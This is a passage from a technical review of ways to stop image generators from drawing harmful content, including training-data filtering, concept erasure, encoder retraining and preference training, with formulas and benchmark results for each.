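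Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that couldn't have been in its training data because it first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character, including 20 detailed descriptions tried five times each. This supports the basic idea of component filtering for closed services. Children are a harder case than a new Pokémon character, though, because they look much more like the adults who remain in the training data.

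They suggest finding out which pictures a generator learns from when it learns to draw children. A picture of a child far away in a crowd may contribute almost nothing, so a detector could ignore such pictures and concentrate on those that contribute more.

A developer could also filter out both parts. If each filter cut the chance of drawing its own part to a quarter, and the two effects were independent, the combination would succeed one sixteenth as often. A user who previously succeeded every time would then need 47 attempts for a 95% chance of success. That is more than with either filter alone, but still far too few. Nobody seems to have tested this. Thorn also warns that ordinary adult-content filters may miss signals specific to abuse material, which therefore requires separate tools.

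### Keeping the pictures but not the concept

Filtering would reduce image quality even with better detectors. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with exact labels, using ImageNet, a collection in which every picture belongs to a known class. It treated 131 classes of dogs and similar animals as safe and the other 869 as unwanted. A generator trained on everything drew the unwanted class in 67% of tests, compared with 2% for one trained only on the safe pictures. But filtering worsened the FID quality score on the safe classes from 7.9 to 10.7, and pictures matched their prompts less well. Developers would probably see a smaller loss in practice, since few would throw away most of their data.

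Their alternative is to train on all the pictures but store the unwanted concept in a branch of the network that the developer deletes after training. They split each caption in two. For a picture of a rifle on sand, one half names the rifle and the other describes "a dark object resting on sand". The first half goes to the removable branch, and the second to a shared branch, which learns about light, materials and surroundings.

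In a small test with handwritten digits, the safe digits 0 to 4 were always thin in the training data, while the unwanted digits 5 to 9 were sometimes thick. After Rajan and colleagues removed the branch, the generator could draw a thick 3, despite training only on thin 3s, but could not draw a 7.

On ImageNet, this generator drew unwanted classes in 0% of tests and reached an FID of 8.4, recovering most of the lost quality. The researchers also tried the method on a larger and more varied web collection. In principle, the method would let a generator learn to draw playgrounds from pictures of children playing on them without keeping the ability to draw children. But someone still needs to identify the unwanted concept in each picture, and what the network learns from a child the detector misses would end up in the part the developer keeps.

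## Edit the model so that it no longer draws a concept or a combination

Component filtering and the removable branch both require a developer to train a generator from scratch. Concept erasure starts with a finished generator, so it takes much less computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas its own method takes 1,000 small training steps. The filtered model also still produced a lot of nudity. On 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the unfiltered version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0.

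A developer can erase one part of a dangerous combination, much as component filtering does, or try to erase only the combination. Most published methods erase one part.

### Train the model away from a concept

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), makes pictures less likely the more clearly they show the unwanted concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

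Here x is a picture, P_old(c | x) is the original model's estimate that it shows c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. To turn this into something a backbone can learn, they express it through the noise predictions that steer each denoising step:

ε_new(x_t, c) ← ε_old(x_t) − η · [ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)]

The term in brackets is the change that the word c makes to the original model's prediction. The edited model learns to make the opposite change, so the word steers the picture away from the concept.

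Training needs only the name of the concept, not pictures. The program copies the model and freezes the original. The copy partly denoises a picture for the prompt c. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two predictions by the formula above and adjusts the copy so that its own prediction matches the result.

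The outcome depends on which weights the program adjusts. The prompt enters the backbone through cross-attention layers, which match each word to regions of the picture. Changing only these layers removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and hardly affects other painters' styles. Changing the other layers removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This suits nudity better, but it also makes other artists' styles less like Van Gogh's. A developer who wanted to erase syringes would probably need to change the other layers, since a prompt for a nurse giving an injection implies a syringe without mentioning one. On nudity, ESD did about as well as training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data.

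### Rewrite the attention weights in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method, UCE, changes only the cross-attention layers. In these layers, the backbone multiplies the vector c for each word by a matrix of weights W, and the result helps determine what the word contributes to the picture. The developer writes a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimises

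Σ_{c in E} ‖W·c − v*‖² + Σ_{c in P} ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²

In the first sum, v* is the output that the original weights give for a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The second sum penalises any change to the preserved concepts. Because both sums are quadratic in W, the best matrix has an exact formula:

W = (Σ_E v*·cᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c·cᵀ) · (Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P c·cᵀ)⁻¹

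The calculation takes less than a minute. It can also handle many concepts at once, up to a point. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them, put the rest on the list to preserve, and tested the model on ordinary captions:

| Artists erased | Match between picture and text | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
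| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

The model still works after 100 erasures but is practically useless after 500. Results for artists' names may not apply to harmful combinations, but a limit of a few hundred erasures would be a serious problem, because HarmfulCmb alone contains 1,000 combinations for only ten themes.

UCE also has a more basic difficulty with combinations. A text encoder lets the words in a prompt affect each other's vectors, so "powder" has a slightly different vector after "syringe" than in a bakery prompt. Call the bakery vector b and the other one b + d. To change what powder does beside a syringe but not in a bakery, the change in the weights, ΔW, has to satisfy

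ΔW·b = 0 and ΔW·d = v* − W_old·(b + d).

If d is small, ΔW must be large, and it will disturb every other word whose vector has a component along d. If the developer keeps ΔW small, either the model still draws the combination or it draws the bakery with less flour.

### What else disappears

Erasing even a single concept makes a model worse at drawing others. Averages over ordinary captions mostly hide this, as they do the side effects of filtering. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, to early Stable Diffusion models and tested them with 5,056 prompts that describe everyday objects by size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". The share of pictures that correctly showed an object meant to be kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and objects similar to the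 erased one were affected most. The edited models still drew the erased object in roughly 23% to 35% of cases.

Saha and colleagues also found that when an object has been erased, the properties a prompt gives it can appear on other objects in the image. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue potted plants. They reported that this kind of leakage increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method.

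In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. They erased objects such as cats and checked whether the model could still draw similar ones such as tigers. In a separate test, they erased one of two things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon, and checked whether the model could still draw the other.

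| Method | Erased object still drawn | Similar objects drawn correctly | Partner drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 57.5% |

UCE does the least damage but also removes the least. The other four methods remove much more and lose about a fifth of the similar objects. The last column shows that erasing one half of a combination to break it up may also damage the half that should stay. Amara and colleagues conclude that erased models aren't yet ready for deployment.

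*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) attributes much of the damage to visual structure that concepts share. A method that removes everything the model associates with "cat" also removes fur, whiskers and four legs, which tigers have too. The paper's method reduces the damage by comparing the target with a small set of concepts to keep and removing only what sets the target apart. The developer still uses a single setting to trade erasure against preservation. *Obliviate* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in a newer kind of generator, autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. Stronger erasure generally lowers their picture quality.

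Other recent work is more encouraging. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, erased styles and objects from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity, an autoregressive model. These models all pass the encoded prompt through one narrow layer on its way to the backbone. The researchers replaced this layer with a small network that does the same job but splits the signal into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any word. They then redirected the features that respond to the unwanted concept. On FLUX.1, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods and preserved other content better. The method can also remove concepts one after another, which tends to ruin models edited with formulas like UCE's. However, Kumar and colleagues didn't test harmful combinations.

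*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removes one target from a prompt that names several things, for example the car from "a yellow car and a green tree". It roughly halves the leakage of properties compared with the method it builds on. But it changes the encoded prompt during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. Despite the word "compositional" in the title, the method isn't designed to stop the model from drawing two harmless things together.

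### Erase the combination and keep its parts

Nie and colleagues try to erase a combination of concepts while keeping the individual concepts. After a developer erases "kids drink wine", the model should rarely draw underage drinking but still draw kids and wine. Their method, CoGFD, first identifies what to erase and then fine-tunes the model.

To find related combinations, one language-model agent starts from "kids drink wine" and proposes others with the same theme, such as "boys drink beer". It also splits each combination into its parts. A second agent checks the proposals and sends back corrections until it finds no more errors. The program then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process from there. The resulting graph links each combination to its parts, to others with the same meaning, and to any it includes.

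Fine-tuning uses a loss with two parts. For a prompt p, let D(p) be the difference between the noise predictions of the edited model and those of the frozen original, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to c_k, the program minimises

L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(c_k))

where α is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the edited model's response to the combination moves away from the original's. It levels off once the two are far apart, so the program gains little by pushing further. The second term grows steeply if the response to any of the parts changes.

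The restriction to early steps matters because a diffusion model settles the main shapes of a picture first and adds the details later. Nie and colleagues tested this with pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. The steps count down from 1,000, which is pure noise, to 0, and the scores measure how well a picture matches its text:

| Steps used for fine-tuning | Score for the combination | Score for its parts |
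|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| 250 to 0 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| 500 to 250 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| 750 to 500 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 to 750 | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 to 990 | 23.1 | 30.1 |

Using the first quarter of the steps lowers the combination's score by almost 11 points and the parts' score by less than two. Even the first ten steps are nearly enough. The graph's links also affect the result. The parts' score dropped to 25.0 when the researchers left out the links between a combination and its parts, and the combination's score fell only to 27.7 without the links between combinations with the same meaning.

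In a further test, they erased 100 object-and-style pairs until the model drew neither the object nor the style when a prompt asked for the pair. They then checked whether the model could still draw the same object in other styles and the same style with other objects:

| Model | Same object in another style | Same style with another object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SD v1.5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
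| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

This is good evidence that CoGFD keeps the individual concepts usable. ESD, which treats the pair as one concept, loses about half of each.

The researchers used HarmfulCmb to test erasure on harmful pictures. For each of the ten themes, they erased one of the 100 combinations and tested the other 99, with five pictures each, and people judged whether the pictures showed the theme. CoGFD produced fewer harmful pictures than the five other erasure methods on all ten themes. The published chart compares only edited models, so it doesn't show how much the harm fell from its original level. The test may also favour CoGFD, because a language model proposed the combinations in the benchmark and language-model agents wrote the list of what to erase. Some of the 99 "new" combinations were therefore probably on that list. In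 practice, a developer would want the list to be as complete as possible, so this overlap is no objection to using the method, but the test gives little evidence about harms that a language model wouldn't propose.

The loss protects each part on its own, but not innocent pictures that show the parts together. A model that has unlearned "kids drink wine" might also fail to draw a family dinner with a bottle of wine on the table, and neither benchmark would detect this. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead, so any picture that differs enough from the original counts as a success.

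### Nine methods on harmful pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested CoGFD and eight other methods on SDXL, a larger model than the ones for which most of these methods were designed. They used the ten TwoHamsters pairs with the most prompts. These are the averages for the unedited model and seven of the methods:

| Method | MDR | CMDR | Both concepts appear | Parts still drawn | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
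|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 22.8% | 6.2% | 81.3% | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| PromptSlider | 24.4% | 6.5% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 74.1% |
| RECE | 32.4% | 6.9% | 71.5% | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| SPEED | 37.6% | 12.3% | 69.5% | 93.2% | 73.8% |
| CoGFD | 37.6% | 11.8% | 69.6% | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| UCE | 38.6% | 10.8% | 65.7% | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 14.9% | 66.9% | 93.3% | 71.9% |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 13.1% | 61.0% | 91.3% | 71.4% |

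KSCU, which fine-tunes the model on key denoising steps, has the best defence rate, but more than half of the prompts still produce the harmful combination. If all prompts carried the same risk, a user who tried twice would succeed about 80% of the time.

Nearly all of KSCU's gain comes from pictures that lack one of the concepts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the number of harmful pictures falls by 219, from about 773 to 554, while the number with a missing concept rises by 203. In a weak model like SD-v1.4, a missing concept is a failure that only looks like safety. In combination erasure, it is what the developer wanted, as when the model draws a syringe but leaves out the powder. CMDR excludes such pictures, so it undervalues a successful edit. A fairer test is whether MDR rises while the model can still draw each part on its own.

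By that standard, CoGFD does fairly well at preserving the parts of a combination, which the edited model still draws 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% before. But it does poorly at preventing harmful pictures, stopping only about a fifth of them. KSCU prevents more, but the model's score on the parts falls by almost five points.

The loss of unrelated concepts is harder to interpret. In the last column, every method loses at least 14 points, including PromptSlider, which hardly changed anything else. In the first version of the paper, which reported a similar score for four pairs, most methods lost only a point or two. Zhang and colleagues may have made the test harder since. They also write that KSCU does the most damage, although their figures show larger losses for RECE. Given what Saha and Amara found, the edits probably hurt unrelated concepts, but by how much is uncertain.

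The four pairs in the first version also show how much results vary from pair to pair:

| Pair | Unedited MDR | UCE | KSCU | CoGFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana and milk | 11.0% | 66.3% | 35.7% | 14.4% |
| Bathing and a camera | 32.4% | 31.5% | 48.7% | 36.9% |
| Mosque and a pig | 6.9% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 16.4% |
| Black man and watermelon | 0.4% | 1.6% | 24.2% | 74.2% |

CoGFD raised MDR from almost zero to 74% for the last pair, while its score for drawing the parts fell from 99.2% to 95.7%. On the other three pairs, it gained three to ten points. UCE succeeded only with banana and milk, where its score for the parts dropped by almost six points. Nobody has explained these differences. They could come from the models' text encoders, the quality of the language model's list, or chance in a single fine-tuning run.

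So combination erasure has worked in a large model at least once. But it still left a 26% chance of harm per attempt, which rises to about 95% over ten attempts if all prompts carry the same risk.

### Independence is the wrong target

Zhang and colleagues argue that erasure fails because it tries to remove something legitimate. The first version of their paper therefore proposes a different mathematical goal. Erasure minimises P(c), the probability of a concept. Logic-oriented alignment should instead aim for

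P(A | B) ≈ P(A),

so that the presence of B, such as white powder, doesn't make A, a syringe, any more likely. This is statistical independence, and it doesn't keep two things apart. If a model draws A in 10% of its pictures and B in 10%, and the two are independent, it draws both in

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or one picture in a hundred. That might be tolerable if pictures came out at random, but users choose their prompts. When a prompt asks for both a syringe and powder, a good generator draws each with a probability close to 1. The product is then also close to 1, and the model still satisfies the formula.

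For example, FLUX.1 draws both concepts for 99.35% of the harmful prompts, so P(A) and P(A | B) must both lie between 99.35% and 100% for these prompts and differ by at most 0.65 percentage points. FLUX.1 therefore passes the test almost perfectly, although it has the worst defence rate of any generator. SD-v1.4 would fail the test because it draws two concepts together less often than independence would predict, even though this makes it safer.

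Independence does suit a different problem, in which the model adds something nobody requested. If a prompt for a person eating watermelon yields Black people far more often than a prompt for a person eating an apple, the model has learned a stereotype, and making eating watermelon and being Black independent concepts would remove it. UCE can already make this kind of correction by adjusting the weights until a word such as "doctor" produces people of different genders and ethnicities in the desired proportions. But a user who explicitly asks for the stereotype would still get it.

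A better goal can start from the standard one for erasing a single concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, define it as making the unwanted pictures as unlikely as possible for prompts that include the concept, while probabilities for all other prompts stay about the same. They use guns as an example and want the model to keep its ability to draw cameras. For a combination, with P for the original model and P′ for the edited one, the goal becomes:

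- P′(A and B | y) ≤ δ for every prompt y that asks for both,
- P′(A | y) ≈ P(A | y) for every prompt y that asks for A without B, and likewise for B.

The first condition requires A and B to be strongly dependent, because drawing one must nearly rule out drawing the other. The developer needs a δ of about 0.5% for the edit to remain effective over twenty attempts, but the best result in the table of four pairs is 26%.

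The later version of the paper drops the formula and asks for models that can isolate concepts that are harmful together without losing the legitimate knowledge behind them, which is close to the two conditions above. Under these conditions, every picture of a syringe and white powder still counts as harmful. To allow the pharmacy scene and block the drug scene, the developer would have to apply the first condition only to harmful scenes and add a third that protects harmless scenes with both objects. An edit can do this only if something inside the model differs between the two kinds of scene.

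### What an edit inside the model could act on

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a difference and didn't find one. Besides FLUX.1's attention maps, which showed no sign of the harm, they examined picture embeddings from CLIP, a widely used network for comparing pictures and text. An embedding is the list of numbers CLIP assigns to a picture. If CLIP treated harmful combinations as a separate category, their embeddings should form their own group. Instead, they lay close to or between the groups for the two harmless parts. A picture of a syringe and powder was also closer to a plain description of its contents than to text naming the harm.

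A method for erasing nudity can rely on a region of the network's internal space that mostly contains nudity. If harmful combinations lie among harmless pictures, erasure fails because removing the region that contains them also stops the model from drawing the harmless pictures.

However, this evidence is fairly weak. The researchers flattened hundreds of dimensions into two to show the groups, which can hide a difference that a simple classifier would find. Their own classifier, MCCU-ViT, uses embeddings from a closely related encoder, and its risk network chose the right category about 80% of the time in the first version. The embeddings therefore contain enough information to recognise labelled harmful combinations, but this doesn't show that they represent harm, because the classifier could have learned only which objects go with which category. A more informative experiment would be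 to train a small classifier on the activations inside FLUX.1, using drug scenes and pharmacy scenes with the same objects, and test it on pairs it had never seen.

If that classifier failed, an edit could still act on the presence of both objects, as CoGFD already does. The knowledge that kids and wine make a harmful picture comes from the language model that writes the list, and the image generator only learns not to draw the listed things together. This may be good enough when innocent pictures of the pair are rare or the product can do without them. For example, a colouring-book app doesn't need to draw cannabis leaves beside cigarette paper.

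A developer could also use the separated features that Kumar and colleagues use, and add a rule that switches off the feature for powder whenever the feature for a syringe is active. The rule would work on meanings instead of exact words, so it should also catch "hypodermic needle", and the generator could still draw powder in a bakery. But the developer would still need a list of pairs, and the rule would remove the powder from the pharmacy as well as from the drug scene. To treat those two scenes differently, the generator has to learn the distinction from examples labelled by people or another model.

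## Retrain how the model responds to unsafe prompts

A developer can use labelled examples to retrain a generator's text encoder, so that unsafe prompts give the backbone different instructions, or to train the backbone on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, so that it favours the safe one. Both methods aim to change how the generator responds to a whole class of prompts, such as violent ones, without deleting any particular concept.

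### Move unsafe prompts to safe positions

The text encoder's embedding of a prompt is like a position in a space where prompts with similar meanings are close together. If the encoder places a violent prompt where a peaceful one would normally be, the backbone generates a peaceful picture.

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained CLIP, whose text half is the encoder in the early Stable Diffusion models. Let u be an unsafe prompt, s the same prompt without the unsafe content, T₀ the original encoder and T the new one. They want

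T(u) ≈ T(s) ≈ T₀(s).

The first part makes the encoder ignore whatever is unsafe in u. The second keeps the encoder's outputs for safe prompts compatible with the existing backbone, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else.

The training data came from ordinary captions. A language model wrote an unsafe version of each caption, covering twenty categories from nudity to drug use, and a generator drew the unsafe versions. This gave 165,000 sets of two captions and two pictures. Training then minimises a weighted sum of four losses. For the text encoder, the two simplest terms are

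−cos(T(u), T₀(s)) − cos(T(s), T₀(s)),

where cos is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term pulls the unsafe prompt to its safe counterpart, and the second holds the safe prompt still. The other two losses do the same by comparing captions with pictures.

The new encoder reduced the share of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, the benchmark of inappropriate requests that Gandikota and colleagues also used. On the researchers' own prompts, the share fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. The I2P result is the better guide because the same language model wrote both the researchers' prompts and the training examples. For hateful prompts, the share fell from 41.4% to 23.6%, about as much as for sexual ones, whereas Friedrich and colleagues found no benefit for hateful content from cleaning the training set.

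Poppi and colleagues also compared their encoder, Safe-CLIP, with one trained on filtered data. They gave each encoder unsafe captions and had it pick the best-matching picture from a mixture of nude photographs and ordinary web images. Ordinary CLIP picked a nude photograph 57.1% of the time, the encoder trained on filtered data 55.6%, and Safe-CLIP 8.4%. So filtering an encoder's training data may achieve very little, although the training sets of ordinary CLIP and the filtered encoder differed in more than the filtering.

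Mapping each unsafe prompt to one fixed safe counterpart can disrupt the rest of the embedding space. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) attribute much of Safe-CLIP's loss of ability to this disruption. They instead move each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe alternative, which recovers up to 8% in classification accuracy.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, set no safe target at all. Their encoder minimises

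(average of ‖T(s) − T₀(s)‖ over safe prompts) + λ · (average of |cos(T(u), T₀(u))| over unsafe prompts).

The first average again penalizes changes to the embeddings of safe prompts. The second is smallest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt points in any direction at right angles to the old one. The weight of the second average, λ, is usually 0.2. Training used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts.

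On four sets of direct requests for nudity, SafeText removed at least 98.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in pictures from the original model. It changed pictures for safe prompts less than half as much as six other methods did, by a standard measure of visual difference. With the larger SDXL model, it removed between 90% and 97% of exposed body parts.

Hu and colleagues tested only nudity, where almost any other image counts as an improvement. Rotating an unsafe prompt's embedding removed 99.3% of the nudity, while lengthening it by an equal amount removed only 35.7%. They take this as evidence that harm depends mainly on the embedding's direction. However, a rotation that large would presumably remove harmless content just as well.

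### Combine a safer encoder with cleaner data

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether a safer encoder still helps when the developer has also cleaned the training set. They trained their generator from scratch with three different encoders: their standard one (T5-Gemma), ordinary CLIP and Safe-CLIP. These are the shares of unsafe output:

| Text encoder | Original training set | Cleaned training set |
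|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (standard) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Cleaning alone lowers the standard model's unsafe output by 4.0 percentage points, and Safe-CLIP alone lowers it by 7.6. Using both lowers it by 11.0 points, close to the 11.6-point sum of their separate effects, so the measures hardly overlap, and a developer who has done one still has good reason to do the other.

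Safety training accounts for only part of the encoder's effect, because switching from T5-Gemma to ordinary CLIP already gains about two points. The fairer comparison is between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, which differ by 5.1 points with cleaned data and 5.5 with the original data. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs on the cleaned set with different random seeds had averages from 14.5% to 19.3%. A five-point gap could therefore be partly due to chance, but it appeared with both training sets and was in the same direction on all four classifiers.

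The researchers also looked for a cheaper fix. If an encoder represented "unsafe" as a single direction, a developer could remove that direction and leave everything else alone. To find it, they averaged T5-Gemma's embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction d. They then removed it from each prompt's embedding e during generation:

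e′ = e − (e · d)d

For 256 prompts with 16 pictures each, 15.6% of the pictures were unsafe before the change and 16.8% after it. When a random direction was removed, 15.4% were unsafe. The margins of error are about 1.1 points, so none of these differences is meaningful.

Friedrich and colleagues count this as further evidence that the remaining unsafe output comes from the backbone. The evidence is weak, because an encoder can represent a request for violence in many directions, and the request can still reach the backbone through those that remain. Safe-CLIP also shows that changing the encoder more thoroughly helps. The test rules out the simplest shortcut, at least for this encoder. The shortcut would be even less promising for a prompt describing a syringe beside white powder, because its harmless words probably have little in common with the average unsafe prompt.

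### Train the backbone to prefer the safe picture

Preference training first became common for chatbots, where people pick the better of two answers and the model learns to produce answers like it. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the safety of image generators. A language model wrote unsafe prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then made each one safe with as few changes as possible. The generator drew both versions, which gave 23,690 pairs without any human labelling. About two thirds of the pairs were for training.

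The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original backbone. It adds noise to a picture x, has both backbones predict that noise under a prompt p, and compares their errors. Let g(x, p) be the new backbone's error minus the old one's. A negative g means that training has made the backbone better at repairing x, and so more likely to draw something like it. With x⁺ as the preferred picture and x⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

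L(p; x⁺, x⁻) = −log σ(β · [g(x⁻, p) − g(x⁺, p)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the program reacts to small differences. At the start the two backbones are identical, both values of g are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the new backbone gets better at the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

AlignGuard adds up two such losses for each pair. The first trains the backbone to favor the safe picture when given the unsafe prompt. On its own, this would teach the backbone to disregard prompts, so the second trains it to favor the safe picture when given the safe prompt, which that picture matches. Without the second loss, pictures matched ordinary captions less well, and the share of unsafe output on the researchers' own test prompts was 16% instead of 7%.

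The choice of preferred picture also matters. When Liu and colleagues used a black image for unsafe prompts, 21% of the output remained unsafe, compared with 16% when they used the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it. A similar but safe picture probably works better because the two pictures in each pair then differ mainly in what makes one unsafe.

Results got worse as the number of concepts grew. The researchers suspected that safety requires too much understanding of context, since a knife is fine in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. They trained a separate set of small additional weights for each of seven categories of harm. To merge the sets, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one and, for every artificial neuron, kept the weights from the set that most often responded most strongly. With the merged weights, 4% to 9% of the output was still unsafe, depending on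 the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single set trained on everything.

On I2P, AlignGuard reduced unsafe output from 36% to 11% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 31% to 8% with SDXL. ESD, the erasure method, reduced it only to 25% with version 1.5 when the researchers gave it the names of the seven categories to erase. Training AlignGuard on a single graphics processor took about two hours per category for version 1.5 and 18 for SDXL.

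It is less clear that the backbone learned to judge context. The weights trained only on hate reduced unsafe output from sexual prompts to 11%, lower than the 16% from weights trained on sexual content. Liu and colleagues attribute this to visual features that the categories share, such as blood. The backbone could also have learned to draw tamer images in general, which wouldn't help it distinguish a kitchen from a crime scene.

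Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, object that such pairs teach a model to sacrifice quality, because the safe picture often ignores much of the prompt or looks worse. They produce the safe picture by redrawing the unsafe one, which preserves its background and style, and they add pairs in which both pictures are safe. Their method, T2I-SPO, then ranks each pair by

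R(x, p) − λ · C(x),

where R is a quality score, C is a safety cost from a network trained on GPT-4o's judgements of which of two pictures is more harmful, and λ is 0.15. An unsafe picture with a quality of 20 and a cost of 2 gets 19.7. A safe one with a quality of 19.5 and a cost of −6 gets 20.4 and becomes the preferred picture. But if the unsafe picture's quality were 21, it would win, and the training would reward the harmful picture.

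On sexual prompts, T2I-SPO produced unsafe images 4.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for AlignGuard. On the full I2P benchmark, AlignGuard was safer, with 13.2% of its images unsafe compared with 17.1% for T2I-SPO. On ordinary prompts, a network that predicts human preferences rated T2I-SPO's images higher than the unedited model's, and AlignGuard's lower. Ruan and colleagues also report the best combined score for safety and quality, but that score uses the same safety cost that their training optimises.

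### What ordinary quality scores miss

Most of these papers measure quality with FID and CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its caption overall. Neither measures whether a picture requested as "three yellow birds" shows three birds, or yellow ones. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with two more detailed benchmarks. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and about 25,800 questions on details such as objects, colours, numbers and positions, which an AI model answers by looking at the pictures. GenEval includes a test of whether a generator can draw two requested objects together.

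The researchers applied each method in the table to Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES moves unsafe prompts to a distant safe position, and AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder so that the backbone responds to unsafe prompts as it does to neutral ones. SAGE is the researchers' own method.

| Method | CLIPScore | TIFA overall | Counting | Spatial relations | Two objects drawn | Unsafe output on sexual prompts |
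|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.5 | 76.3% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| DES | 25.5 | 71.6% | 59.3% | 51.7% | 30.1% | 1.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 63.1% | 44.5% | 41.9% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 60.1% | 56.6% | 40.5% | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 60.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| SAGE | 26.4 | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.8% | 34.4% | 1.2% |

DES shows the problem most clearly. Its FID is slightly better than the unedited model's and its CLIPScore is close, but it loses 4.7 points on TIFA and 13 points on questions about food. AdvUnlearn loses 19 points on counting and 15 on colours. For Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, some decline was already visible in the ordinary scores. Safe-CLIP's FID, for example, worsens from 17.2 to 33.4.

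The exact size of Safe-CLIP's loss is uncertain. The paper also reports a CLIPScore of 25.7 for Safe-CLIP with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the same text encoder as version 1.4, so the two figures may come from different versions of Safe-CLIP. However, four of the five researchers had worked on SafeR-CLIP, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

Their explanation is a collapse of the embedding space. For B harmless prompts with embeddings z₁ to z_B, each of length 1, and an average embedding z̄, they define the spread as

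S = (1/B) · Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

and divide the retrained encoder's spread by the original's. A ratio below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together. The ratio is 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn. They also check whether each prompt keeps its nearest neighbours. In the original space, "three golden retrievers" is close to "three dogs" and far from "cat", but retraining can bring the cat nearer. If prompts for two and three dogs end up in almost the same place, the backbone has trouble telling them apart.

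This can happen even though every method tries to keep safe prompts in place, because the usual loss measures each prompt's shift separately. Many small, individually acceptable shifts can together distort how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. Food prompts, which lost the most accuracy under DES, also contracted most, with a ratio of 0.68. Across the eleven types of TIFA question, accuracy loss correlates strongly with contraction.

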